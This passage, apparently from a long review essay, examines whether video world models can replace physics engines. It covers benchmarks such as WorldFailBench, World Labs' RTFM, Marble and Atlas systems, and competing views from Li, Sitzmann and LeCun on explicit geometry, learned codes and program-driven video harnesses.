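A physics engine has to do more than any of these systems does. Wang and colleagues compared world models with conventional simulators on eight capabilities: building objects and scenes, calculating physics, interaction, control, stability, reporting the simulation's state, variety and evaluation. They concluded that world models can already replace simulators for interaction and control, but only in specific settings. The models couldn't guarantee that physical laws hold, gave little information about the state and didn't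 reliably reproduce long simulations. A user who repeats an action may get a different result.

Robotics researchers still have good reasons to want a replacement for physics engines. Choromanski and colleagues point out that someone has to build a digital copy of every object, that soft objects are hard to simulate, and that making the images look real can take months. A video model can start from a photograph instead of a digital copy of each object.

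*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. In the largest part of the benchmark, five policies attempted 20 two-armed tasks in a simulator called RoboTwin, with 50 attempts at each task. The same policies then attempted the tasks inside the world models, from matching starting positions.

The benchmark measures how policies fail as well as how often. In one example, a robot collecting laundry drops the cloth in the reference run, but in the world model it tries to pick up the basket. Both attempts count as failures, so the success rates agree. An engineer relying on the world model would try to improve the robot's choice of target when the problem was its grip. On RoboTwin, the models misestimated how often policies chose the wrong action or carried out the right one badly, by an average of 15.9 to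 33.5 percentage points depending on the model. All of them, including the one that tracked success rates best, were also poor at predicting the stage of a task at which each policy tended to fail.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate dropped sharply from one to the other, for instance after a basket moved. The world models understated the change in 95.2% of cases. Suppose a policy's success rate really falls from 80% to 20% when the basket moves, and the model predicts a fall from 75% to 65%. The prediction correctly shows that moving the basket makes the task harder, but a company that used those figures to decide where the robot could work safely would make a serious mistake.

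*GigaWorld-1* (2026) includes this kind of risk in its definition of a good evaluator. A world model that grades policies should preserve their ranking, chances of success and risk profile, not just look plausible. The systems tested so far are much better at preserving the ranking than the other two, so Li's warning is strongest against using a video model as a full substitute for a physics engine.

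### What video leaves out

Karcini and colleagues think the debate about models misses the main bottleneck in robotics. There are many recordings of people doing things, but a robot can't learn directly from most of them. A video of someone placing a cup on a tray doesn't record the force of their grip or the commands that would make a robot's hand do the same. The robot may not be able to copy the movement, because its hand has a different shape.

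The position paper uses "grounding" for the missing step of turning such recordings into the contacts, actions, goals and measures of progress that a robot can learn from. It proposes wearable sensors to capture some of this information, methods for translating human movements to different robots, world models with better physics, and systems that learn from a robot's failures after deployment. Generated video still needs grounding. A clip that looks right without accounting for contact, force or friction may help train a network's visual perception, but Karcini and colleagues do not consider it a reliable basis for control.

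They also describe how errors can compound when a robot plans with a world model. A false prediction leads to a bad action, which puts the robot in a situation less like the training data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. They want models to output uncertainty estimates so that a robot can detect when not to rely on the predictions.

DreamZero supports part of this argument, because its robot recordings supplied the link between images and commands, the grounding that Karcini and colleagues ask for. But it weakens another part, because once that link existed, 12 minutes of human video improved the robot's performance without any labels for force or contact. Regular corrections from the cameras also limit how much errors compound, though they can't undo a spill or a broken glass.

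### Prediction at the resolution of decisions

*What Should a Robot Dream About?* calls Li's taxonomy correct and underused but disputes her view that simulation is the linchpin. It argues that a controller needs predictions only as detailed as its decisions require. A robot reaching for a mug has to know where the mug is and whether its grip will hold. It doesn't need the pattern on the mug, which a renderer would draw, or an exact model of the whole kitchen, which a simulator might contain.

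If a gripper opens to 10 centimetres and the mug is 8 centimetres wide, the robot can be up to a centimetre off to either side and still close its fingers around the mug. Every prediction within that range leads to the same successful grasp, so more accuracy doesn't help. Karcini and colleagues similarly argue that, when a robot opens a drawer, the handle and the drawer's movement matter more than the texture of the background.

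Speed is another argument for simpler predictions. A robot that plans by comparing many possible actions may need about 10,000 predictions for each move, according to the essay. At DreamZero's 0.15 seconds per prediction, making them one after another would take 25 minutes. DreamZero avoids this by producing an action directly instead of searching for one.

The essay's author favours predicting in a compressed code, as Yann LeCun does, and cites V-JEPA 2 as evidence. After training on a million hours of internet video and about 60 hours of robot video, V-JEPA 2 could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. But the author admits that such models also have weaknesses. Many predict the average of the possible outcomes, so if a cup might either slip or stay put, they predict a half-fallen cup, which never happens. Codes learned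 from appearance may also leave out contact and force.

Some decisions need finer detail than a camera can resolve. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel covers half a millimetre at a distance of 50 centimetres. That is ample for the mug, where a centimetre of error spans 20 pixels. But fitting a key into a lock with a tenth of a millimetre to spare requires finer detail than one pixel provides, so a robot would probably have to do it by touch.

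The author accepts that Li may be right about a different kind of model, since Li wants one that serves every user and the essay is about the one that moves a robot's gripper. A factory planner checking whether a new machine will fit still needs measurements of the room, even if the robot working there doesn't.

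## What World Labs builds instead

The factory planner's question of whether a new machine will fit in the room is a fair test of Li's own products. World Labs has released three main world models since October 2025. RTFM returns only pictures, so the planner would have nothing to measure directly. Marble and Atlas also return geometry, but the outputs the company lists for them don't include the machine's weight or the floor's friction.

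| System | Takes in | Puts out | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM (October 2025) | one or more images, with camera positions | frames | only the camera |
| Marble (November 2025) | text, images, panoramas or video | splats, meshes and video | effects such as smoke, in the video |
| Atlas (September 2026) | text, images, camera positions and depth maps | images, video, depth maps, point clouds and splats | some parts of a scene, such as cars |

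### RTFM

The Real-Time Frame Model draws a scene from new viewpoints as a user moves through it. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes how it works:

1. Each input picture has a pose, which is the position and direction of the camera that took it.
2. The network turns the pictures into internal activity, which is its only representation of the scene.
3. When the user moves, the program works out the new pose and fetches stored frames from nearby.
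4. The network generates a frame for the new pose that fits the ones it has fetched.

World Labs estimates that interactive 4K video at 60 frames per second takes more than 100,000 tokens per second, or 360 million in an hour. No affordable model could consult all of them for every new frame. Using poses to fetch only nearby frames keeps the computation per frame from growing with the length of the visit. The company therefore promises that the world "will never be forgotten", which goes well beyond Google's claim of several minutes for Genie 3.

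But RTFM's task is easier, because nothing in its scenes happens while the user is looking elsewhere. An old picture of a still room stays accurate, but it wouldn't show that a cat had since jumped onto the bed. World Labs lists moving worlds and interaction with them as future extensions.

Li's description of renderers fits RTFM, which World Labs calls "a learned renderer". In 2025 the company presented the model's lack of explicit geometry as a strength, arguing that hand-designed structures such as meshes don't easily improve with more data and computing power. Google makes a similar case for Genie 3. Less than eight months after World Labs made this argument, Li cited the same feature in her essay as a reason not to rely on renderers for engineering.

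### Marble

World Labs opened Marble to everyone in November 2025, after a limited test that began in September, according to Contrary Research's *World Labs*. A user submits a description, pictures or a video and, after a wait, receives a whole environment. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) says users can view these worlds on the web or export them to other tools.

Marble's main format for viewing is the Gaussian splat, a soft ellipsoid with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To colour a pixel, a program follows the line of sight through the splats from front to back and adds up what each contributes:

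C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ ∏ⱼ﹤ᵢ (1 − αⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the colour of a splat and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past the splats in front. If three splats in a row each have an opacity of 0.5, they supply 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the pixel's colour, and whatever is behind them supplies the rest. A mug made of splats can look solid from every side without having an exact surface.

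The collision mesh, a shell of flat triangles, gives a physics engine the surface that splats lack. Suppose a is a corner of one triangle, n is a direction of length 1 pointing straight out of it, and p is a point on another object facing the triangle. The engine calculates:

d = (p − a) · n

If d is positive, the point is still outside the shell. If d is negative, the point has gone through, and the engine has to push it back.

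The splats and the mesh describe the same scene separately, so their shapes can differ. If the simplified mesh fills in the hole in the mug's handle, a simulated robot will still see the hole but won't be able to put a finger through it.

DeepLearning.AI's *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces* contrasts Marble with earlier models, whose worlds users typically couldn't save and revisit. Being able to return to a saved world gives Marble an advantage over RTFM for the factory planner, who can measure the room, change it and measure it again. The article also reports that Marble can add smoke or flowing water, but only in its video output. A physics engine can't use the flow of water in a video for its calculations, so in this respect Marble is also a renderer.

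### Atlas

Atlas combines the two approaches. It generates frames as RTFM does and can generate a depth map, which gives the distance to what each pixel shows. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) says the model can use more than a hundred input images, although two or three are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction.

A depth map and a pose are enough to place a pixel in space. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier, a pixel that is 100 pixels right of the image's centre and 20 metres deep is a point 100 × 20/1,000 = 2 metres right of the camera's line of sight. The pose then converts this position into coordinates that all the images share. Repeating this for every pixel gives a point cloud, and Atlas fills the gaps and turns the cloud into splats.

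The camera poses have to be accurate. If the estimated direction of one camera is off by one degree, objects 20 metres away from it end up 35 centimetres out of place.

World Labs trained Atlas with rectified flow, the straight-line form of flow matching in the Wan equations. Atlas learns to generate depth maps as well as pictures, so its training presumably penalises wrong distances directly, unlike the usual loss for video generators. Li's complaint that developers optimise renderers for looks therefore applies only partly to Atlas. Atlas still has the problem of missing information, though, because a photograph can't show what is behind a wall.

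One of the company's demonstrations nearly reverses Li's drone shot. From a single ground-level photo of a garden, Atlas generated an aerial view with the garden in place and invented surroundings. A second photo added the real cottage next door, and a third added the main house. World Labs sums this up as "the more it sees, the less it imagines." In another demonstration, Atlas flew a virtual camera high above Stanford's Main Quad using two to 25 photographs taken from the ground. Ground-level photographs can't show the top of a flat roof, so Atlas must have invented some of the view.

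World Labs suggests using Atlas to inspect construction sites, where these guesses would matter. If nobody had photographed the north wall, the model might show it as finished. In a Hacker News discussion started by johnsutor (2026), a co-founder who posts as jcjohns described a safer mode that predicts depths only for surfaces in the input pictures and leaves everything else blank. Inspectors would want this mode, though film-makers would probably prefer that Atlas fill in the missing wall.

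### Renderer or simulator?

The company has described Atlas in several ways. The September announcement says it "serves as a world simulator". On the same day, jcjohns placed it "somewhere between renderer and simulator". In November, World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) introduced a version that streams up to 15 frames per second while a user steers, and raised the idea of models like Atlas as "generative renderers".

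*李飞飞World Labs发布Atlas* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, discusses whether Atlas is a real world model. It classes Atlas as a simulator because a program can read the diameter of a cup or the distance from a table to a wall directly from its output. This follows Li's June definition, which allowed a representation to qualify on geometry alone.

jcjohns defined simulators more strictly in September, saying that they "predict how the world responds to actions". Marble's mesh and Atlas's splats don't meet this definition without a separate physics engine.

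Atlas can generate some motion, such as cars driving through a New York made of candy. But one user pointed out that in the demonstrations based on real video, the scene generally stays frozen while the camera moves. The co-founder replied that the company planned to improve scene motion.

He also corrected a user who thought World Labs was betting on explicit geometry. He wrote that many of the results in the announcement are frames generated without an explicit three-dimensional representation, and that Atlas still keeps them consistent. For those results, the company relies on the kind of model Li had warned about in June. Unlike an ordinary video generator, Atlas lets the user specify the camera's path exactly and ask for geometry when a job requires it.

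### How accurate Atlas is

World Labs tested Atlas against five open models built specially for three-dimensional reconstruction. Each model received pictures with their camera poses and had to predict a point in space for every pixel. If the true point is p and the prediction is p̂, the relative error is usually:

e = |p̂ − p| / |p|

The company reports the average error on seven collections of scenes, converted to percentages here.

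| Collection | Atlas | Lowest error among the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| DTU (small objects) | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| ETH3D (buildings and outdoor scenes) | 0.93% | 1.14% |
| NRGBD (computer-generated rooms) | 0.65% | 1.05% |
| ScanNet (rooms) | 1.24% | 1.57% |
| 7-Scenes (rooms) | 3.78% | 3.93% |
| Tanks and Temples (large objects and buildings) | 4.24% | 4.02% |
| KITTI (streets filmed from a car) | 6.00% | 6.02% |
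| Average for a single model | 2.53% | 2.87% |

This is a good result for a model that also generates pictures, but it is still too imprecise for some of the jobs Li had in mind. With an error of 2.53%, a wall 4 metres away would be off by about 10 centimetres, which could determine whether the planner's machine fits. The error was largest on streets, the setting of Li's drone shot, and the lead over the specialists almost disappeared there. At 6%, a car 20 metres away would be off by 1.2 metres.

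The test is also easier than ordinary use because the models received the camera poses, while someone with a few phone pictures has to estimate them from where the pictures overlap. Pictures alone don't determine the overall scale, so without a known length the whole room could come out too large. The test also measures error only in what the pictures show, not in the parts Atlas invents, because there is no true position to compare those parts with unless someone measures the real place.

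World Labs also had outside raters judge whether Atlas or a video model better followed a planned camera movement. The raters preferred Atlas to MiniMax's H3 in 75% of comparisons, to Gemini Omni Flash in 81% and to Seedance 2.5 in 94%. But Atlas received the path as exact camera positions, while the video models received it in words. The company acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of the video models. The result mainly confirms that coordinates direct a camera better than sentences do.

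These figures all come from World Labs. According to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, the company published no paper, model card or code with the announcement, which makes the figures hard for outsiders to check. The closest thing to independent evidence is users' observations of the demonstrations. In johnsutor's thread, one user saw dominoes appear and vanish in a scene of them falling. Another found that a drum set and a vending machine were flat layers that nobody could walk around. A user planning to hang paintings asked whether Atlas would match the exact size of a wall, and got no answer.

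### The difficulties of simulators

Another user in the same thread called Atlas useless for roughing out video-game levels because it produced splats without collision surfaces. World Labs addressed this when it released Atlas in November. The World Labs homepage lists a tool that converts splats into meshes for games and interactive environments. The quality of those meshes depends on the underlying geometry, and Li had described in the World Labs essay how generated geometry goes wrong.

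Some meshes have the wrong scale. If a generated mug is 10% too large in every direction, its volume is 33% too large. The mug looks normal on screen, but a physics engine that calculates mass from volume will make it a third too heavy, and a robot trained on it would learn to grip too hard.

Other meshes cut through themselves or their neighbours. Many physics engines push overlapping objects apart with a force proportional to the depth of the overlap. Suppose the generated mug weighs 300 grams and its base is sunk 5 millimetres into the table, which a viewer wouldn't notice in a still picture. With a contact stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a typical order of magnitude for a hard surface, the engine pushes the mug up with a force of 500 newtons, about 170 times its weight. The mug shoots off the table as soon as the simulation starts.

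Li also admits that simulating several kinds of matter together takes a lot of computation. The mug's motion can be described with 12 numbers, which give its position, its orientation and how fast each is changing. But if a program divides the 300 millilitres of coffee in it into cubes a millimetre wide, it must track 300,000 cubes. Halving the width for a more accurate splash makes eight times as many cubes and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. The coffee and the mug also push on each other at every step, and a soft hand around the mug would add a third calculation that depends on the other two.

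The shortage of data may be the hardest problem. Li complains that three-dimensional data with physical labels is far scarcer than video. 虎嗅网 adds that people rarely record things like friction coefficients, and suggests that Atlas needs fewer labels because it has geometric and physical constraints built in. It is right about the geometric constraints, since poses and depth maps are part of the model's design, but nothing in the company's description supports the claim about physical ones. Atlas handles only text, images, poses and depth maps, none of which measures force or mass.

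World Labs expects scale to help. It says that each increase in training compute gave Atlas new abilities, though it gives no figures, and that Atlas is much larger than RTFM and was trained on orders of magnitude more data. RTFM was already built on the expectation that simple methods improve with more computing power. Developers of video generators expect the same. Scale is much more likely to help a model learn an object's shape than its weight, because pictures show shape but reveal little about weight.

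### The robot pipeline

The last difficulty Li admits is the gap between simulation and reality. To work on it, World Labs bought SceniX, which builds simulations for robotics and joined on 21 July 2026. A week later, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presented a method called real-to-sim-to-real. It turns recordings of one physical task into many controllable simulations, trains and compares policies in them, and moves the result to a real robot.

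The main benefit is variation. World Labs says that once a task is in the simulator, a team can change the objects, their positions, the robot's motion, the lighting and the background. A policy trained to pack a box in a thousand slightly different rooms is less likely to fail when someone moves a lamp. The list leaves out friction, which matters as much as any of these when a robot is holding something slippery.

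According to 虎嗅网, robots trained this way packed boxes, wound cable and moved test tubes. Their policies were transferred directly from the simulator to real arms, which ran continuously for an hour. This is the best evidence from robotics for Li's side, because the simulated experience evidently prepared the robots for real contact. But an hour is a short trial. If each attempt took a minute and none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

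The results may owe little to the models World Labs had built itself. *李飞飞World Labs收购SceniX，物理AI训练正从“采数据”走向“造世界* (允中, 2026) reported that they appeared only a week after World Labs bought SceniX, and Atlas came out five weeks after that. The Atlas announcement said that the model "aids in" building simulations of rigid, jointed and deformable objects, but it doesn't explain how much of the objects' motion comes from Atlas and how much from a physics engine.

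According to 虎嗅网, the team judged its simulator by whether it ranked policies in the same order as real-world tests. The success rates themselves didn't have to match. The article compares this to the Wright brothers using a wind tunnel to find out which wing shapes were better before building one. The standard is sensible, but Google had already applied it to Veo, a video model, and Veo met it. Passing the test therefore doesn't set World Labs' simulator apart from the renderers Li distrusts, and the hour on real arms is stronger evidence for her case.

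Li discussed the SceniX purchase with the roboticist Yunzhu Li and Martin Casado of a16z. 钛媒体, the site that ran the "painted skin" headline, published a contributor's account titled *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局*. It opens with the claim that pure video models can't give robots useful feedback because they lack physical and spatial consistency. Stated that broadly, the claim conflicts with the Veo results. It is more plausible for tasks such as winding cable, where success depends on contact and tension that a camera barely registers.

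### The sale to AMD

World Labs is now part of AMD and no longer has to find customers for simulation by itself. World Labs (2026) announced on 28 September that it had agreed to join AMD and expected the sale to close by the end of the year. The companies' partnership began in 2025, with World Labs training and running its models on AMD's chips. AMD said on 16 November that the purchase was complete, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026).

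Li is now AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president. Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall, who ran World Labs with her, continue to lead the team. AMD plans to have its engineers and the World Labs researchers develop hardware and software together. Oreskovic describes the deal as a new part of AMD's competition with NVIDIA.

The sale changes the commercial interest behind Li's argument. When she wrote the essay, her company's value depended largely on whether customers wanted explicit worlds more than video. AMD can sell processors to developers of either. It gains most if world models of every kind need a lot of computing power, as World Labs has said they do since RTFM. Frameboy, for example, runs on a powerful cloud server, which costs more than drawing a stored scene on the user's own machine.

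World Labs also says the combined group is committed to "widely accessible open models". It hasn't said whether Atlas will be one of them. If it is, other researchers could measure how far its invented walls are from real ones, and run the tests with returning cats and falling balls that they have used on video generators.

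## Whether spatial understanding requires explicit geometry

Even if Li is right about the faults of video generators, explicit geometry may not be the best remedy. There are at least three alternatives, which differ in what a system stores and what it predicts.

| Approach | What it stores | What it predicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit 3D output (Li) | splats, meshes or point clouds | the shape of a scene | shape alone doesn't determine how things move |
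| Learning from raw images and actions (Vincent Sitzmann) | whatever the network finds useful | the next images now, and eventually a robot's actions | recordings that pair images with actions are scarce |
| Prediction in a learned code (Yann LeCun) | a compressed code that people can't read | the next code | the code may leave out something important |
| A program paired with a video model | named variables and rules | outcomes by rule, images by the video model | anything without a variable has no consequences |

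### Li's reasons for explicit geometry

Li explains her preference more fully in interviews than in her June essay. TMTPost's *Fei-Fei Li Lays Out Vision for Spatial Intelligence and Hybrid World Models* quotes her on next-frame prediction, a common way to train models on video. She called it powerful because the world is continuous, but said it "collapses a 3D world into 2D frames". A model that outputs geometry specifies a position for each surface, so nobody has to infer the positions from images afterwards.

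Li doesn't claim that spatial understanding always requires explicit geometry. In the same interview, she pointed out that animals navigate extremely well without perfect 3D reconstruction. She also denied being LeCun's rival and said a universal world model would need both explicit and implicit representations.

Her company's other argument is that 3D helps people and machines work together. World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) proposes 3D as a medium for space that people and software can both read and write, as they do text. An architect can move a wall in a mesh and send the file to an engineer, who adds a beam and sends it back. They couldn't do this with a network's internal activity. But the argument only requires a model to produce geometry on request, and the model could represent the building in some other way internally.

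Geometry also leaves out the laws of motion. The notes to Latent Space's *After LLMs*, a podcast with Li and her co-founder Justin Johnson, distinguish predicting orbits from discovering the law F = ma. A file with a planet's exact position on every past day contains perfect geometry, and a network could learn to predict later positions from it. But that pattern alone wouldn't let the network calculate that the planet would need to move 41% faster to keep the same circular orbit around a star twice as heavy.

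Li told her interviewer she had seen no evidence that transformers can discover such laws, though she expected progress in physical reasoning within five years. According to TMTPost, she said that Marble's behaviour is largely statistical too. The podcast notes mention two possible improvements, attaching physical properties to splats and training neural networks to imitate physics engines, so Li's full remedy includes physics as well as geometry.

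### Sitzmann's case against a separate 3D step

Vincent Sitzmann, who leads the Scene Representation Group at MIT, predicts in *The Bitter Lesson of Computer Vision* that researchers will soon stop using 3D representations in robots and other AI systems that act in the world. The title refers to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods with enough computing power eventually beat systems built around human ideas of how to solve a problem.

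Sitzmann argues as follows:

1. The real test of perception is successful action. If a robot empties a dishwasher, it must have perceived what mattered.
2. Researchers separated vision from control because learning the whole path from images to actions used to be too hard.
3. Networks are starting to make the whole path learnable.
4. A form that people chose for the middle of the path, such as a point cloud, then becomes a bottleneck.

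Sitzmann asks readers what real problem a perfect 3D reconstruction of the room they are in would solve. A robot would still need another program to interpret the reconstruction and decide what to do. This is a good point about robots, but a factory planner who needs to know whether a machine will fit could use the reconstruction immediately. Sitzmann partly accepts this. He thinks meshes may be a reasonable way for people to work with a machine on architecture or manufacturing, but he would train the model on raw data before teaching it mesh formats.

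His main evidence comes from History-Guided Video Diffusion, a video model that two of his students built. It generated new views of filmed homes that looked far better to him than those from any 3D-based method he had worked on. But this is evidence about appearance, and a generated kitchen can look better than a reconstructed one even if its worktop is 10 centimetres too long, which is the kind of error Li worries about.

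Sitzmann doesn't think video generators will solve robotics either. An interactive video model could let robots practice cheaply, but training one requires recordings that pair images with actions, and these are scarce outside driving. He also knew of no clear demonstration that a video model could easily become a robot policy. DreamZero has since come closer to showing this, although it needed 500 hours of robot recordings.

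He was more enthusiastic in an interview with Woods (2026), *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*. He said writing physics simulators by hand "just doesn't work", and that video models offer a first glimpse of a universal simulator. The first claim is too strong, since World Labs reports that robots trained in simulation packed real boxes. He also compared today's video models to goldfish, because they forget whatever is off screen. Woods writes that solving this will take architectures that maintain "a consistent internal map". Such a map would store the scene, as Li wants, but training would determine its form.

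*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply to Sitzmann by a member of a Brown University computer vision lab, objects to his description of 3D as hand-crafted. Objects have shapes and positions that instruments can measure. A CT scanner, for example, reconstructs a volume from X-rays, and researchers treat the result as raw data. Reconstruction from photographs could count as measurement in the same way.

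The reply distinguishes a physical quantity from the digital form that records it. A chair's shape is a fact, but people choose whether to record it as triangles, splats or a grid. Sitzmann could accept the fact and still object to making every model use one of those forms.

The author at Brown University also suggests that models may learn more efficiently from 3D data. Video generators need millions of hours of footage, whereas TRELLIS was trained on fewer than a million 3D objects, and reconstruction networks such as VGGT used 8 to 20 million pairs of images and point clouds. However, TRELLIS generates objects and doesn't predict events, and VGGT benefited from earlier training on ordinary pictures. These figures therefore don't show that models can learn the same things more efficiently from 3D data than from video.

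### LeCun's learned code

LeCun also rejects pixel generation as the basis for AI that acts, but he doesn't propose meshes instead. He wants a model to compress each observation into a learned code and predict the next code. *What Should a Robot Dream About?* traces the argument to a paper he published in 2022 and sets the two kinds of training loss side by side. Slightly simplified, they are:

L_pixel = ‖ô′ − o′‖²

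L_code = ‖g(z, a) − f(o′)‖²

Here o′ is the next frame and ô′ is the model's prediction of it. The encoder f turns a frame into a code, z is the current code, and g predicts the next code from z and the robot's action a.

A frame of 768 × 512 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers, while a code might contain a few thousand. Suppose a robot is reaching for a mug in front of a window. The pixel loss gives leaves blowing outside as much weight as an equally large part of the mug. With the code loss, the encoder can ignore the leaves, which makes the next code easier to predict.

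The encoder could also discard all information about the frames. If f outputs zero for every frame and g always predicts zero, the code loss is perfect but the model has learned nothing. Developers have to prevent this, for example by training the encoder separately and then freezing it. The loss of information about contact, mentioned earlier, is a milder form of this failure.

V-JEPA 2's success with robot arms shows that this approach can work. The essay's author generally sides with LeCun but thinks the strongest version of LeCun's view is hard to reconcile with the robot world models of 2026, because the most capable ones are video models. These models benefit from training on internet video at a scale that a robotics lab can't reproduce.

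The approach would be of little use to the factory planner because the code contains no readable lengths. A probe could estimate the lengths, but only after training on scenes with known geometry.

### A program decides and a video model draws

The remaining approach stores the state in ordinary software. In *State World Models*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a system for interactive stories and games in which a program determines what happens and a video model draws it. They call the software around the video model a harness.

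Before a game begins, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) turns a description of the world into a set of variables, actions and rules. One rule might be that a chest opens only if the player has the key. Another model estimates where things are in the opening picture, and the harness represents them as plain boxes in a 3D scene. Each turn then has these steps:

1. The player chooses an action, such as opening the chest.
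2. The program checks the rules against the stored state and decides the outcome.
3. It updates the variables and boxes, and makes a rough preview clip that shows the layout and the camera's path.
4. It writes an instruction for the video model that describes the event and how the clip must end.
5. The video model generates a few seconds of video from the instruction, the preview and the last frame of the previous clip.
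6. A vision-language model watches the result and proposes updates to the state. The program accepts only those that fit its rules.
7. The final frame becomes the starting picture for the next turn.

In the POMDP notation used earlier, the program supplies the transition model T and the video model supplies the observation model O. The video model is MiniMax's H3, used with no extra training.

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair have the same first frame, action and rules, but they should end differently because a hidden value differs, such as whether the player has the key. They ran eleven video models on the cases without the harness. Each prompt included the hidden value and the relevant rule, which was enough information to determine the right ending.

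| Set-up | Both clips end correctly | Both end correctly and never show the wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, given the rule | 32% | 14% |
| Wan 2.2, also told the ending | 48% | 26% |
| H3, given the rule | 32% | 0% |
| H3, also told the ending | 64% | 4% |
| H3 with the harness | 92% | 90% |

Given only the rule, H3 ended 66 of the 100 clips correctly but got both clips right in 16 of the 50 pairs. In the other 34, it showed the same ending in both clips, so one was right and the other wrong. This suggests that it often drew whichever ending suited the picture, regardless of the hidden value.

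The harness always specifies how H3 should end the clip, so the fair comparison is between 64% and 92%. The improvement may come partly from clearer instructions. The ordinary prompts described both possible outcomes, and H3 often showed both in one clip. The harness describes the outcome that the program has already determined.

An AI judge scored the clips and agreed with the majority of human raters about the ending in 91% of a sample of 102. The results are good evidence that the system can draw outcomes dictated by hidden values, but not that the program predicts the real world, because the same rules that decided the outcome also defined the correct answer.

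Geometry played little part in the result. For these tests, the harness gave H3 written instructions and the first frame but no 3D preview. Even without the first frame, the two endings differed in 96% of pairs. The result depended on explicit state that a mesh doesn't record, such as who has the key.

On a separate benchmark, adding the 3D preview raised the score for following camera movements from 69.0 to 77.7. But the full harness scored lower than H3 alone on both physical plausibility (68.8 versus 69.3) and consistency (77.8 versus 83.8). The program can specify that the chest must open, but H3 still generates the lid's motion.

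### Writing the motion as code

*VideoCoCo* (Haodong Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the program more control over motion. A coding agent turns each prompt into a program for Blender, a 3D graphics package, specifying the objects, their physical properties and how the scene changes. Blender runs the program to produce a plain white draft of the video. Another agent writes an instruction about materials, lighting and style, and a video-editing model follows it to turn the draft into a realistic clip.

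Ordinary video editors handle these white drafts badly, so the team adapted one called OmniWeaving. They trained it on 3,000 drafts paired with realistic versions that Seedance 2.0 had made. These are the average scores on PhyGenBench, a test of physical common sense:

| System | Score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| OmniWeaving alone | 0.475 |
| OmniWeaving with Blender drafts, no extra training | 0.506 |
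| VideoCoCo, best trained version | 0.558 |
| Wan 2.2 (5B), no program | 0.544 |

Without extra training, the drafts account for only 0.031 of the 0.083-point gain, although Haodong Li and colleagues conclude that the drafts supply most of the physical improvement. Some of the rest may come from following the drafts more closely, and some may come from imitating Seedance, a stronger generator that the team didn't include in the comparison. The judge was GPT-4o, and AI judges tend to be poor at physics, so the small lead over Wan is weak evidence for the method.

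On the physics part of another benchmark, VBench-2.0, the average rose from 52.18% to 77.88%. CogVideoX-1.5, an ordinary video generator, scored 77.04%. VideoCoCo was better at mechanics, with 92.31% against 80.80%, but worse on materials, with 68.42% against 83.19%. The materials category includes mixing colours and dissolving substances, which are harder to describe in a short program than the path of a falling object.

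An explicit program can also be wrong. The height in metres of a ball dropped from two metres, after t seconds, is:

h = 2 − 4.9t²

The ball lands after 0.64 seconds. If the coding agent failed to halve the acceleration and wrote 9.8 instead of 4.9, the ball would land after 0.45 seconds every time the program ran. The final clip might look fine, but the error would be in a line of code that someone could find and correct, unlike a similar error inside a video generator.

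### What the program leaves out

A program tracks only what its code can represent. Suppose H3 draws a candle falling over as the chest opens. If the program's rules include fire, the vision-language model can report the fallen candle and the program can burn down the room. If the rules don't include fire, the candle has no effect on later turns.

The picture can also contradict the program. If H3 draws an open chest when the rules say it is locked, the program records a drawing error and keeps the chest locked, even though the player has just seen it open. The harness failed to produce the right pair of endings in 8% of cases, so a long game would probably include some contradictions.

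The plain boxes in the 3D scene are too coarse to describe a hand's pose or the folds of a cloth, so Zhang and colleagues leave such details to the video model. Blender can represent much more, but Haodong Li and colleagues report that turbulent fluids are difficult. A program could specify that coffee spills from a mug, but computing where every drop goes would take far more work.

This is close to Sitzmann's complaint that human choices become a bottleneck. The choice suits a game, where the designer decides what matters, but it is riskier for a household robot, which will meet objects and accidents that nobody listed in advance.

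### Simulation as the linchpin

Li writes in her essay that a model that masters simulation can also produce pixels and actions, while one that masters only rendering or only planning "cannot do either". In a later interview, excerpted by a16z, she said more cautiously that a simulator "could become" a renderer or a planner.

The word "only" makes part of the claim ambiguous. If it means that a model can do nothing except render, then by definition the model can't simulate or plan. If it means that developers trained the model only to render, the claim is about what models learn from such training, which experiments can test. Probes found implicit geometry in Wan, which suggests that models learn a good deal about scenes this way, and DreamZero suggests that what they learn helps with planning.

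An agent may also learn more about the world from planning than Li allows. According to *What Should a Robot Dream About?*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide range of long-term goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. In principle, researchers could extract that model from the agent's choices. A good enough general planner would therefore contain some kind of simulator. But the essay warns that the extracted model might be too rough for planning anything new, and it needn't include explicit geometry.

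Simulation alone doesn't produce pictures, which is why both of the program-based systems need a video model. It also isn't enough for choosing good actions. A program can apply the rules of chess perfectly and still play badly. If a robot can choose among 10 movements at each of 10 steps, there are 10 billion possible sequences, and a perfect simulator that tested 1,000 per second would need almost four months to try them all.

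The best argument for Li's ordering is that one picture can fit several states, as with the opaque mug. A simulator that records whether the player has the key can handle both cases, while a renderer has to infer the difference from the prompt or earlier frames. The paired cases tested this, and the video models did badly even when the prompt contained the answer.

This supports keeping an explicit state when outcomes depend on hidden facts or when people need to check the result. It doesn't show that a robot needs a full 3D simulation just to choose its gripper's next movement.

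### The unified model

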